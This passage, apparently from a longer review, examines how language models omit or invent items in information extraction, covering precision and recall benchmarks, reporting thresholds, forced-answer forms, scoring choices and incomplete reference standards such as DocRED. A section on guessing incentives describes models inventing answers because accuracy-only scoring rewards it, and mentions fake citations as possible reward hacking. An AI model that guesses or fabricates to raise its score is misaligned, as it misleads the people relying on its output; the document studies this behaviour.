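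On documents of up to 10 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 88.2% precision and 87.7% recall. On documents of more than 50 pages, it had 83.7% precision and 26.5% recall. Its output for the longer documents was still mostly correct, but it left out most of the records, despite an instruction in the prompt to include every row. On tables of more than a thousand rows, its F1 was 1.5%.

Coding agents did far better on the long documents. Codex had 94.0% precision and 78.6% recall, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, had 89.4% precision and 87.5% recall. These agents can go back to the document several times, and their instructions recommended writing a script to extract the rows of large, regular tables. Such a script works much like the Python function in the word-list tests, in that the model writes the rule and a program lists the items.

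Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service, and their product came first overall. That is a reason to be careful with the ranking. Their affiliation matters less for the gap between Gemini's precision and recall, which doesn't depend on how rival products performed.

One explanation for the omissions is context limits, because a system will stop early if it can't get through a document in one pass and has no method for continuing. Ferguson and colleagues put more weight on the length of the output. A complete answer for one of their credit agreements takes about 900 tokens, while one for a research paper takes about 25,000, mostly because of the citations. All four models that could open the credit agreements produced valid output every time. For the research papers, which are less than a third as long as the agreements, only 39% of attempts by the six models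 were valid.

The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of document differ in more than output length. The failures also differ from a list that ends too soon. Of the 103 invalid outputs across the whole benchmark, 41 were empty, 31 had a misplaced comma that made the file unreadable, and only 9 were cut off partway. A user will notice an empty reply at once, but might not notice that a tidy table ends at row 300 of 1,000.

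The AI companies offer modes that force the output into the required format, but these helped only in some cases. With these modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because every provider rejected the résumé schema. On the research papers, however, GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6% to 51%.

Another option is to divide the work, but Tan and colleagues found that going through one paper at a time recovered missing items and also added spurious ones.

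### The reporting threshold

A model may also find an item but leave it out because the evidence is uncertain. Long and colleagues suspected this of GPT-4o in their scoping review. A short calculation shows when leaving an item out is the better choice.

Let p be the probability that an item belongs on the list. Let c_FP be the penalty for including a false item and c_FN the penalty for omitting a true one.

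- Reporting the item has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, because the item is false with probability 1 − p.
- Leaving it out has an expected cost of p × c_FN, because the item is true with probability p.

Reporting is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN. Rearranging this gives the reporting threshold:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and any item that is more likely true than not should go on the list. The threshold rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, if a false item is four times as bad as a missed one, and falls to 0.2 if a missed item is four times as bad as a false one.

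Suppose the trial report has ten vague sentences, each with a 70% chance of describing a real adverse event. With a threshold of 0.8, the model leaves out all ten, so the list misses about seven real events and avoids about three false ones. This is the right decision under the given penalties, because the seven omissions have a total penalty of 7 units and the three false items would have had a total of 12. A user who cares more about completeness would still count the seven omissions as errors.

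This account describes how a language model behaves, without assuming that it calculates p or has explicit penalties for errors. The probabilities implied by the model's choices may be inaccurate. The account predicts that pressure against false items will increase omissions unless the model also gets better at telling true items from false ones.

Prompts can push models to leave out true items. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an agent's instructions, in this case for extracting clauses. Rules aimed at precision cut recall by 9.6 points when used alone. Adding rules that required full coverage restored recall and improved precision further.

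*TriggerBench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a different task, where a model must remember to act when a certain situation comes up. A prompt that penalised GPT-5.2 for acting unnecessarily improved its accuracy by 13.3 points on one set of cases where it should do nothing. Accuracy fell by 4 points on ordinary cases where it should act, and by 35 points on a harder set.

Training can have the same effect. In *BEACON*, a system for labelling the tactics in cybercrime cases, further training raised precision on one label, "collection", from 0.53 to 0.83 but cut recall from 0.83 to 0.42. *BEACON* (2025) attributes this to the trained model applying the label only when the text contains stronger evidence for it.

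Models also differ in how much they leave out, even without any special prompt. In *EPPCMinerBen* (2026), a benchmark based on messages between patients and their clinicians, the reasoning model QwQ extracted evidence with about 79% precision and 55% recall, while an 8B model had 27% precision and 86% recall. LLaMA-3.1-70B scored in the mid-to-high 70s on both, so a better model can avoid some of the trade-off between precision and recall.

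Pipelines often add their own threshold for accepting items. A check that can only delete items may raise precision, but it can never raise recall. The graph machine learning leaderboard, for example, rejects any doubtful result and has far higher precision than recall. *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes literature reviews with several layers of quality control, and puts the remaining risk of hallucination below 0.5%. Its abstract gives no comparable figure for omissions.

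Barali and Paudel provide the most direct evidence that how much a model leaves out can depend on the request. They gave eight open-weight models documents with fewer items than the schema specified. In one condition, the schema set a minimum number of entries, but the prompt added, "If the document contains fewer than k, list all available ones." In another, the software enforced the minimum, so the model could not end the list before reaching it.

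| Request | Lists longer than the true count | True items left out |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Minimum, with permission to list fewer | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |

Telling the models they could list fewer items made the lists slightly less likely to be too long, but the models left out more true items, even though the added line asked for all of them. The enforced minimum cut omissions to about half the original rate, so the models must have been able to produce many of the missing items when they had to keep writing. However, nine in ten lists were then too long.

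## When models invent items instead

A fixed form can lead a model to invent an entry for every field the source has no information for. The number of such fields can determine whether omissions or hallucinations are more common, even with the same model.

### Fields without an answer

Suppose a model omits 5% of the values that a source contains, invents a value in 10% of the fields for which the source has none, and makes no other mistakes. The table shows the results for two forms with 100 fields each.

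| Fields with an answer | Fields without one | Omissions | Inventions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2 | 6 | 86% | 95% |
| 95 | 5 | 4.75 | 0.5 | 99% | 95% |

On the first form, the model invents three items for every one it omits, while on the second it omits more than nine for every one it invents. Recall is the same on both because it doesn't count fields that should stay blank.

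More generally, let a be the share of fields that have an answer, m the omission rate in those fields and h the invention rate in the others. Inventions outnumber omissions when (1 − a) × h is greater than a × m, which rearranges to:

a < h / (h + m)

Here the tipping point is 0.10/0.15, so inventions outnumber omissions if fewer than two-thirds of the fields have an answer. If a better model invented values in only 1% of the unanswerable fields and still omitted 5% of the rest, the tipping point would be 0.01/0.06, or about 17%. Inventions would then outnumber omissions only if more than about 83% of the fields were unanswerable.

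A form designed for full trial reports can have many unanswerable fields when it is filled in from abstracts, which often leave out details such as the number of patients. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications on automated extraction, of which only 30 used full texts and the rest used titles and abstracts.

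Only 17 of these publications used large language models, but several linked hallucinations to information that was missing or only implied. In one case, models fine-tuned on randomised trials were given reports of other kinds of study and supplied details that a reader would expect from a randomised trial. Models without fine-tuning also made up participant numbers. The review covers literature up to August 2024 and gives no rates for these errors, so it is better evidence of how they arise than of how often current models make them.

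### Small models

In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on licences for American hydropower projects. They cut the licences into 209 overlapping chunks of 1,000 words and asked for the same 17 fields from every chunk, including the dam's name, the minimum water flow and any rules on stream temperature. They told the models to enter "null" for any field the chunk didn't cover. A single chunk of a long licence is unlikely to cover more than a few fields, so most of the 3,553 resulting cells presumably had no answer.

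The table gives the results when the prompt asked for all 17 fields at once. The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False values per 100 true values in the source | Missed values per 100 true values in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.211 | 0.975 | 365 | 3 |
| Llama 1B | 0.189 | 0.987 | 424 | 1 |
| Llama 3B | 0.210 | 0.950 | 357 | 5 |
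| Qwen 14B | 0.629 | 0.490 | 29 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.697 | 0.575 | 25 | 43 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.691 | 0.862 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama 70B | 0.586 | 0.875 | 62 | 13 |

The three smallest models missed almost nothing, but about 80% of their output was false. Yoon and colleagues reported recall of 0.929 to 1.000 and precision of 0.151 to 0.432 for these models across several ways of prompting. The recall range excludes the run with the highest precision, in which the prompt sorted the fields into six categories. In that run, Llama 3B had a precision of 0.432 but a recall of only 0.616, and it still returned about 2.1 false values for every true value it missed.

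The small models' low precision is the evidence of over-inclusion, because it shows that most of what they returned did not belong. Yoon and colleagues treat near-perfect recall as a sign of hallucination, but a perfect extractor would also have a recall of 1.000. Comparing precision with recall is a quick check, because false positives outnumber false negatives exactly when precision is lower.

By that check, Qwen 14B and GPT-OSS 20B mostly omitted items, while the two largest models over-included, as the small models did, but far less. So larger models don't always lean more towards omission.

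The study's reference standard is a weakness because another model, GPT-4o mini, produced it. Some of the "false" values may be real ones that GPT-4o mini missed, and others may be real numbers from the licence put in the wrong field, so it isn't clear how many were invented. But the larger models had a precision of 0.59 to 0.70 against the same reference, so errors in the reference can't explain most of the gap.

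Two of the study's other findings are less convincing. Every model had an F1 of zero for mean and peak annual flow. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to systematic hallucination when information is absent, but if no chunk contains the information, there are no true positives to find, and a single invented value is enough to give an F1 of zero. The study also had each model check its own answers. Qwen 14B's reported recall rose from 0.490 to 1.000 after this check, which should be impossible because the check can only reject values.

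Yoon and colleagues suggest that absence is hard to recognise because it has no distinctive features. A minimum flow requirement comes with a number and a unit, but nothing in a chunk marks the lack of one. A model that is poor at telling whether an item is present will tend to enter something plausible.

### One question at a time

Small models can also invent more when a prompt splits a form into separate questions. In *ConstructCIE*, the models looked for seven kinds of cause or circumstance in 530 accident reports, such as faulty equipment or careless behaviour, and for 11 more specific factors within them. The researchers compared two strategies:

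- **Joint extraction** asks for all seven main factors in a single output, then extracts related specific factors together.
- **Individual extraction** takes one main factor at a time. The model first decides whether the report contains it, then looks for the specific factors that belong to it.

The hallucination shares given earlier for Llama3.2-3B were 87.4% with individual extraction and 28.8% with joint extraction. The difference was smaller for larger Llama models, with shares of 36.0% and 19.4% for the 11B model and 19.0% and 14.9% for the 70B model. For two Qwen3.5 models, the share never exceeded 3.7%.

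A likely reason is that many of the separate questions had no answer. By the published frequencies, an average report contained about four of the seven main factors and fewer than four of the 11 specific ones. For example, only 6.4% mentioned a managerial failure. Both strategies' prompts allowed the answer "None", but a small model asked only about managerial failures may respond as if the question implied there was one.

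The wrong entries don't include omissions, so these shares can't show whether Llama3.2-3B invented more than it omitted. The shares also count any entry that doesn't match a string of text in the report, so they could include loose paraphrases.

The F1 scores suggest that individual extraction made the small model worse, rather than just changing its mix of errors. With 30 worked examples in the prompt, Llama3.2-3B had an F1 of 51.3% with joint extraction and 7.1% with individual extraction, even when an entry only needed the right keywords to count as correct. Without examples, it did badly either way, and individual extraction scored slightly higher (14.5% against 10.7%).

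Capable models can benefit from separate questions. On the same keyword measure, again with 30 examples, individual extraction raised Qwen3.5-27B's F1 from 76.3% to 80.5%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, judging words one at a time also worked better than listing them, but the model was given each candidate word and only had to answer yes or no, whereas with the accident reports it also had to find the text.

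Yoon and colleagues tried something similar with the hydropower licences. The model first marked each field "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether it had an answer, then extracted only the "yes" and "maybe" fields. Precision fell for all seven models, although this step should have reduced false values. Qwen 32B's precision dropped from 0.691 to 0.025, and Llama 3B extracted nothing correctly. A drop this large in a fairly capable model suggests a problem with the procedure itself, and Yoon and colleagues had warned that models might lose context between the two prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence against first asking whether a field has an answer.

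### Forms that require an answer

Some output formats have no way to record that a value is missing from the source. *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions* (Pelgrom and Grahn, 2025) used a prompt from an accounting software company to extract data from 3,000 Swedish receipts. The output format allowed empty entries for the date, the shop's name and its organisation number, but required numbers for the tip, the discount and the total VAT. If the VAT line is torn off a receipt, a model that follows this format has to enter a number anyway, and a bookkeeper who sees a zero can't tell whether it means "no VAT" or "not found".

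The study can't show how often this leads models to invent items, because Pelgrom and Grahn removed every field that had no entry in the reference standard. It does show that two models can make very different kinds of errors on the same form. ARIA, a model that users can run on their own hardware, made 4,858 errors in 15,000 fields, and about 74% of them were blanks. GPT-4o made 644 errors, and only 11% were blanks. Most of its errors were near misses, such as a misread digit.

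ARIA left some fields blank, but it also invented values in others. Pelgrom and Grahn counted 129 errors in which ARIA entered a word or number that seemed to come from its training data instead of the receipt, compared with 103 for GPT-4o. Most of the values ARIA invented were dates.

An explicit instruction to abstain can reduce inventions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test of such an instruction on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Neither model answered any question it should have declined, but both declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. In the worked example's terms, h fell to zero while m was at least 10%, so omissions would outnumber inventions on any form with at least one answerable field. The test was small, used old models and did not involve extracting data from long documents.

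Allowing a model to leave a field blank does not always stop it from inventing a value. The prompts for the hydropower licences and accident reports allowed blanks, but small models still filled fields with false values.

### The incentive to guess

The best-known explanation is that developers reward this behaviour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and a blank earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

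If two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on a test that counts only correct answers. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which Kalai and colleagues argue favours models that guess.

But if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). This is the reporting threshold with c_FP = L and c_FN = 1. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

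*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers but also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

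SimpleQA tests what a model remembers, not what it can find in a document. In extraction, the incentive to guess depends on how a benchmark scores blanks. Suppose a source has a 50% chance of containing a field's value, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If only correct values earn a point, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and a blank earns nothing. If a correct blank also earns a point, leaving the field empty is better because it earns 0.5 on average. Pelgrom and Grahn's scoring drops fields without a reference entry, so it would not penalise a model for inventing values in them. Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark would count each invented value as a hallucination.

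The type of field should matter too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess has a fair chance of being right. The "study design" field on an extraction form is close to multiple choice, but a guess at the number of participants will almost always be wrong, so the incentive to guess is much weaker there.

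*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. Researchers trained models with a reward for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A rebuttal, *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), argues that better scoring can't solve the problem because a language model has no mechanism for detecting when an answer lacks support. On this view, "I don't know" is another phrase a model learns to produce in certain contexts. That may be true, but someone filling in a form mainly needs the model to leave blanks in the right places. GPT-4o did so in the abstention test, apart from some unnecessary refusals. The small models in the hydropower study fit the rebuttal better, since they were allowed to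 enter "null" and still returned mostly false values.

Smaller models can also learn when to abstain, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper. The hydropower study cannot show whether size determines this ability, because its models differ in training as well as size. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a related problem with Kalai and colleagues' original analysis, which attributes hallucination to both inability and incentives but does not test their effects separately.

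## Reading precision and recall across settings

The smallest models in the hydropower study had far lower precision than recall, so they clearly returned too much. In most studies the two scores are closer, and the gap between them is easy to misread.

Dividing recall by precision shows what the gap measures, because the true positives cancel out:

Recall / Precision = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) = items in the output / items in the reference standard

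In the running example, recall divided by precision (82.5% / 97.1%) is 0.85, which is also the 34 output items divided by the 40 true ones. Recall is therefore lower than precision when the output is shorter than the reference standard and higher when it is longer. The direction of the gap shows only which list is longer, not how accurate the output is. A model that returned 34 adverse events, only one of them right, would have 2.9% precision and 2.5% recall, but the same ratio of 0.85.

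Precision and recall depend on how many items the model extracts correctly, but also on the scoring method. Scoring the same output differently can raise or lower the scores, and sometimes change which of the two is higher.

### Different tasks, different gaps

Tan and colleagues report precision and recall separately for many kinds of question, which makes their benchmark a good test case. It has 52 research papers from five fields. The 9 to 11 papers in each field share a single topic, such as the energy use of hotels or the link between compassion and burnout. Five models answered the questions without search tools or the ability to run code.

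The table gives precision, then recall, in per cent, when a model received all the papers from one field in a single prompt. Here, an answer counts as correct if it has more detail than the reference standard, but not if it has less.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One study detail (country, sample size or population) | 70.9 / 71.3 | 68.2 / 68.2 | 76.0 / 76.4 | 66.2 / 68.1 | 64.9 / 68.1 |
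| One method field (statistical method or variables) | 69.9 / 78.6 | 71.6 / 73.2 | 66.4 / 71.9 | 61.8 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 64.7 |
| Linked method fields (such as a pair of variables and the method that relates them) | 50.1 / 48.6 | 62.2 / 50.5 | 44.0 / 44.9 | 38.2 / 36.0 | 24.9 / 20.2 |
| Consolidated list of study details | 94.8 / 86.9 | 95.4 / 81.1 | 81.1 / 78.7 | 68.0 / 61.7 | 73.7 / 73.9 |

For single study details, precision and recall are nearly equal. A paper usually has one final sample size, for example, and the model usually gives one. A wrong answer lowers precision and recall equally, so the two scores stay equal however many answers are wrong. This is a simpler explanation than the models omitting about as often as they invent. Gemma 4's scores are identical, which fits this explanation, and its errors here may well be almost all wrong values or mismatched wording.

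All five models had higher recall than precision on single method fields, so they over-included. Tan and colleagues mention extra labels and methods with little support in the text. Some of the extra items probably do appear in the papers. For example, a paper may name six statistical tests when the question asks only for those that measure an association. A model that lists all six has over-included without inventing anything.

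The consolidated lists show the opposite pattern, with higher precision than recall. To make them, the model had to filter or merge what it had found, for example by listing only the studies with more than 100 participants. Nearly everything Gemma 4 listed was correct, but it left out almost a fifth of what belonged on the lists.

The 95.4% precision may be too high, though, because for these lists Tan and colleagues average only over papers that contribute something to the reference list. If a model wrongly lists a study with 80 participants, the mistake would apparently not be counted, because that study isn't in the reference list. Omissions are still counted, so the 81.1% recall is more reliable.

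### One paper at a time

Tan and colleagues also gave each model the papers one at a time, then had the same model merge its answers. A single prompt for a whole field is 107,000 to 176,000 tokens long, while one paper averages 12,000 to 16,000. The next table shows how processing papers separately affected the consolidated lists of methods and variables.

| Model | All papers together (precision / recall) | One paper at a time (precision / recall) |
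|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3 / 59.8 | 60.5 / 72.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.7 / 49.6 | 65.6 / 71.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.1 / 39.9 | 61.7 / 57.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.4 / 42.1 | 60.5 / 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.9 / 39.1 | 61.0 / 51.2 |

Gemma 4's main error changed from omission to over-inclusion when it received papers one by one instead of combined. If its scores came from one pooled set of items, then for every 100 items in the reference standard, its omissions would have fallen from about 50 to 29 and its false items would have risen from about 22 to 37. Someone who tested Gemma 4 only on the combined papers would plan for the wrong kind of error if they later gave it papers one by one.

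Only Gemma 4 lost precision while gaining recall, though Tan and colleagues describe the change as a trade of precision for recall. The other four models improved on both. The gap between precision and recall reversed direction only for Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.5. GPT-5.4 included too much in both settings, and both Qwen models' lists stayed too short.

Part of the benefit of processing one paper at a time seems to come from keeping related facts together. Gemma 4's F1 for extracting pairs of variables was about the same with all papers together (58.3%) as with one at a time (58.9%). When it also had to extract the statistical method for each pair, F1 was 40.1% with all papers together and 56.4% with one at a time. This suggests that the long prompt made it much harder to match pairs to the right method, but only slightly harder to find the pairs.

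Some of the low recall comes from answers that failed completely. Before any clean-up, 66 of Qwen3.5-9B's 390 answers with the combined papers were empty lists. At least some of these failures apparently remained after the clean-up, because the model's F1 for variables and their units was 0.0%. Recall doesn't distinguish these empty lists from lists that look finished but lack some items.

Splitting up the work did not help with single study details, where the models' average F1 fell from 69.6% to 63.0%, mostly because of MiniMax-M2.5. Across three runs on the combined papers, that model's F1 for these questions had a standard deviation of 18.4 points, so a gap of a point or two between its precision and recall means very little. GPT-5.4 had only one run, so its variability is unknown.

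Better lists also did not reliably lead to better totals. Some questions asked for a single figure, such as how many different countries the studies came from. For study details, the final answer was exactly right 45.0% of the time with all papers together and 33.3% with one at a time, even though the lists were better with one at a time. For methods and variables, the rates were 2.2% and 2.7%. An omission and an over-inclusion can cancel out in a count, so a correct total is weak evidence that the list is complete.

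### Strict matching and wrong values

The scores above all use the middle of Tan and colleagues' three levels of strictness. The next table shows F1 at each level, averaged over the five models and both ways of presenting the papers.

| Task | Exact matches only | Extra detail also accepted | Missing detail also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One study detail | 53.4% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Linked study details | 20.7% | 42.7% | 71.3% |
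| One method field | 56.1% | 64.0% | 66.9% |
| Linked method fields | 35.8% | 42.5% | 47.2% |

For linked study details, such as a population with its country and sample size, the same answers score 20.7%, 42.7% or 71.3%, depending on how lenient the scoring is. The highest score suggests that the models usually find the right study population but describe it differently from the reference answer, so the lowest score alone understates their ability. Scores for linked method fields rise much less under lenient scoring, so more of those errors are probably real.

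Over half of the improvement for linked study details comes from the last step, which accepts "children" when the reference standard has "children aged 5–18 years". The model has left out the age range, but no level records this as an omission. The two stricter levels treat the answer as a mismatch, and the lenient level treats it as correct. The age range may be irrelevant to someone counting studies of children but essential to someone choosing a dose.

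Scoring strictness changes how many items match but not how long either list is, so it can't reverse the gap between precision and recall within a document. Suppose that 10 of the 33 correct adverse events in the running example have less detail than the reference standard. Lenient scoring counts them as matches, which gives 97.1% precision and 82.5% recall. Strict scoring leaves 23 matches, which gives 67.6% precision and 57.5% recall. The gap narrows from 14.6 to 10.1 points, but the ratio of recall to precision is still 0.85.

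Ten wrong patient counts would produce the same strict scores. In both cases, seven events are absent from the list and ten are listed with a vague description or a wrong number, but a reader could take the recall of 57.5% to mean that all 17 are absent.

The matching is another source of error. Tan and colleagues had a language model decide whether each output item matched the reference standard. Two people independently judged 100 of the same pairs and agreed on 93. Where they agreed, the model gave the same verdict 85% of the time.

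How strictly reviewers define an error can matter more than how strictly they match items. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) collected 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from the same 142 consultations. Models proposed thousands of possible errors, and other models accepted or rejected them. Fox and colleagues repeated the review of 1,295 of these candidates with the same model and evidence but a more lenient instruction. The model accepted 9.3% of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

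Omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in the strict review, compared with 54% to 86.3% in the three audits of clinical notes described earlier. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in review standards alone could produce a spread this large, and they suspect that their own standard undercounts omissions. A physician on the team judged nine important candidates that the strict review had rejected and found that all nine were real errors. So the usual claim that omissions are the most common error in scribes' notes depends partly on how the auditors defined an error, as does the 23.1% figure.

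### Averaging by document or by item

Tan and colleagues calculate precision and recall for each paper and then average across papers. This prevents a few papers with very long lists from dominating the result. Their nine medical papers contain 328 effect sizes, while the 11 social science papers contain 153, so a pooled score would give the average medical paper more than twice the weight of the average social science paper.

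The choice can reverse the apparent direction of error. Suppose a model extracts adverse events from ten trial reports. Nine are short, with two events each. In each of these, the model finds both events and adds a false one. The tenth has 40 events, and the model finds 20 of them and adds no false ones.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten reports | 70.0% | 95.0% |
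| All items pooled | 80.9% | 65.5% |

Averaging scores by document shows the model over-including, while pooling all events shows it omitting. Both results are accurate, since the average describes a typical report and the pooled score describes a typical event. The pooled score is the better guide for someone who needs a complete table of events. Models have tended to leave out the most from long lists, so an average by document will often make omission look rarer than it is.

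Averaging also explains why some published scores seem inconsistent. For single method fields with all papers together, GPT-5.4 had 69.9% precision and 78.6% recall. The harmonic mean of these is 74.0%, but the reported F1 is 70.0%. Tan and colleagues calculated F1 for each paper and then averaged the scores, which can give a lower result than calculating F1 from the average precision and recall.

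The two figures differ only if the balance between precision and recall varies from paper to paper or question to question. For example, a model might have 100% precision and 50% recall on one paper and the reverse on another. Precision and recall both average 75%, which looks balanced, but F1 is 67% on each paper because the model left out half the items in one and returned twice as many as it should have in the other.

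### When the reference standard is incomplete

So far, the running example has used a perfect reference standard. Now suppose that the person who made the standard overlooked 10 of the 40 adverse events. The model's output is the same as before, with 33 real events and one invented event. Of the 33 real events, 26 are among the 30 in the reference standard and 7 are among the 10 that the person overlooked.

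| | Complete reference standard | Incomplete reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the reference standard | 40 | 30 |
| Matching output items | 33 | 26 |
| False positives | 1 | 8 |
| False negatives | 7 | 4 |
| Precision | 33/34 = 97.1% | 26/34 = 76.5% |
| Recall | 33/40 = 82.5% | 26/30 = 86.7% |

A model that mainly omits events now looks as if it mainly over-includes them. Seven of the eight "false positives" are real events that the person overlooked. Three more of the model's omissions are no longer counted because the person missed those events too.

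Gaps in a reference standard can only lower measured precision, because correct items missing from the standard are counted as errors. Their effect on measured recall depends on which items are missing. If people overlook events at random, measured recall will be about right on average. If people and models overlook the same obscure events, as in this example, it will be too high.

The gap reverses when the output is longer than the reference standard but shorter than the true list, as 34 is between 30 and 40. There is a simple test for this:

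Items in the reference standard / true items in the source < measured precision / measured recall

Here the left side is 30/40, or 0.75, and the right side is 76.5/86.7, or 0.88, so the model really omits more than it adds. The test matters only when precision is below recall. If precision is above recall, a more complete reference standard would only show more omissions. This problem is therefore less likely to affect a finding that a model mostly omits than a finding that it mostly over-includes, provided the reference standard contains no false items.

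The conclusion about the small hydropower models is secure. For the smallest, precision divided by recall is about 0.22, so the conclusion would change only if the reference standard lacked more than 78% of the true values. GPT-5.4's over-inclusion of method fields is less secure. The ratio there is 0.89, so the conclusion would change if the reference standard lacked a little over 11% of the true items. This figure is rough because the scores are averages by paper. One person, a computer scientist, made the reference standard for all five fields and checked each paper a second time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the risk of fatigue and idiosyncratic choices. There is no direct evidence that more than a tenth of the items are missing, but nobody has independently annotated the papers to rule it out.

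### How incomplete reference standards are

Some reference notes are very incomplete. Fox and colleagues compared clinicians' notes with transcripts, using 53 notes from one public collection and 45 from another. Researchers often use both collections as reference standards. All 98 notes differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The notes omitted facts, contained errors, and sometimes turned a tentative remark into a firm diagnosis. An AI scribe that recorded those facts correctly would score lower when judged against these notes.

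However, a clinician may leave out a fact on purpose. Fox and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model extract facts from consultations they had written. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human authors' lists, but it returned 42.4 facts per consultation against the authors' 24.1. With the authors' lists as the reference standard, recall would be 99.4% and precision only about 57%. A further check found only 13 important facts that the authors had overlooked, in 7 of 30 consultations. Most of the extra facts were therefore probably minor details or finer divisions of facts already listed, and it would be misleading to call them hallucinations or gaps in the reference standard.

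The best-documented case is DocRED, a 2019 dataset of short Wikipedia passages. It is used for relation extraction, which means finding facts that link two named things, such as a song and its producer. A passage has about 20 named things, so there are almost 400 ordered pairs to consider. To save time, the dataset's creators gave annotators suggested facts from a database and an older model, and asked them to delete the wrong ones and add any that were missing.

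In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) had two experts label 96 DocRED passages from scratch, at about half an hour per passage. Their set had 3,308 relations, compared with 1,214 in DocRED for the same passages. The suggestions given to the original annotators had missed 2,141 of the 3,308, and the annotators had added only 47 of those. Huang and colleagues explain that finding a missing relation meant going through the pairs one by one, which was the work the suggestions were meant to save. A reference standard that people make by correcting a model's output is likely to have the same weakness.

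Huang and colleagues then scored the same systems against both versions. ATLOP, one of the best, had 66.3% precision and 59.1% recall on the original labels, and 90.3% precision and 29.5% recall on the complete ones. It was leaving out about 70% of the relations, though the original labels had made it look fairly balanced. ATLOP had learned from DocRED's training data, in which many true relations also carry no label, so it had in effect learned to omit them.

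A different group, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022), later made a larger revision in *Revisiting DocRED*. They had newer models suggest relations for 4,053 passages, and two people checked each suggestion. In the evaluation passages, the average rose from 12.3 to 34.7 relations per passage, so about 65% had been missing. For example, the original version listed only one of the two producers of a Taylor Swift song, although the passage names both. Tan, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their revision may also have missed some relations, because it too started from suggestions.

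The revision, Re-DocRED, makes it possible to repeat the running example with a recent model. Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?*, asked GPT-5.2 for the relations in 998 passages and scored the same answers against both the original and the revision. The percentages below come from Sun's counts for one set of first answers, which contained 15,825 relations.

| Reference standard | Relations in it | Matching output items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
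|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocRED | 12,275 | 4,241 | 26.8% | 34.5% | 0.30 |
| Re-DocRED | 34,631 | 7,302 | 46.1% | 21.1% | 0.29 |

GPT-5.2 seems to include too much when scored against the original labels and to leave things out when scored against the revised ones, though its F1 barely changes. Over half of its answers still don't match the revised labels. Some of these mismatches are formatting problems, because the scoring program counts an answer as false if it can't link a name in the answer to the passage.

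An incomplete reference standard can also lead developers to choose a worse system. Sun had GPT-5.2 edit its own answers, and it deleted 6,942 relations. By the original DocRED labels, 14% of the deleted relations were true and the edits raised F1 from 0.302 to 0.329, so a developer using those labels would have kept the editing step. By the revised labels, 31% were true and F1 fell from 0.289 to 0.272.

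Training can go wrong in the same way. When Sun used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model on DocRED, the model's output shrank by 18% and its F1 rose by 0.025. The gain disappeared on the revised labels, and about a fifth of the relations the model had stopped extracting were true.

DocRED is an extreme case, since an annotator who fills in 14 fields per trial is much less likely to miss two-thirds of the answers than one who faces 400 pairs. But open lists raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and the remedy is again to check the supposed errors. *Kastor* (2025), on training small language models to extract relations, reports such a check. For one version of the model, which rarely omitted facts, more than half of the false positives could count as discoveries missing from the reference standard. Precision alone could not have distinguished this version from another that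 omitted many facts and whose false positives were mostly real errors.

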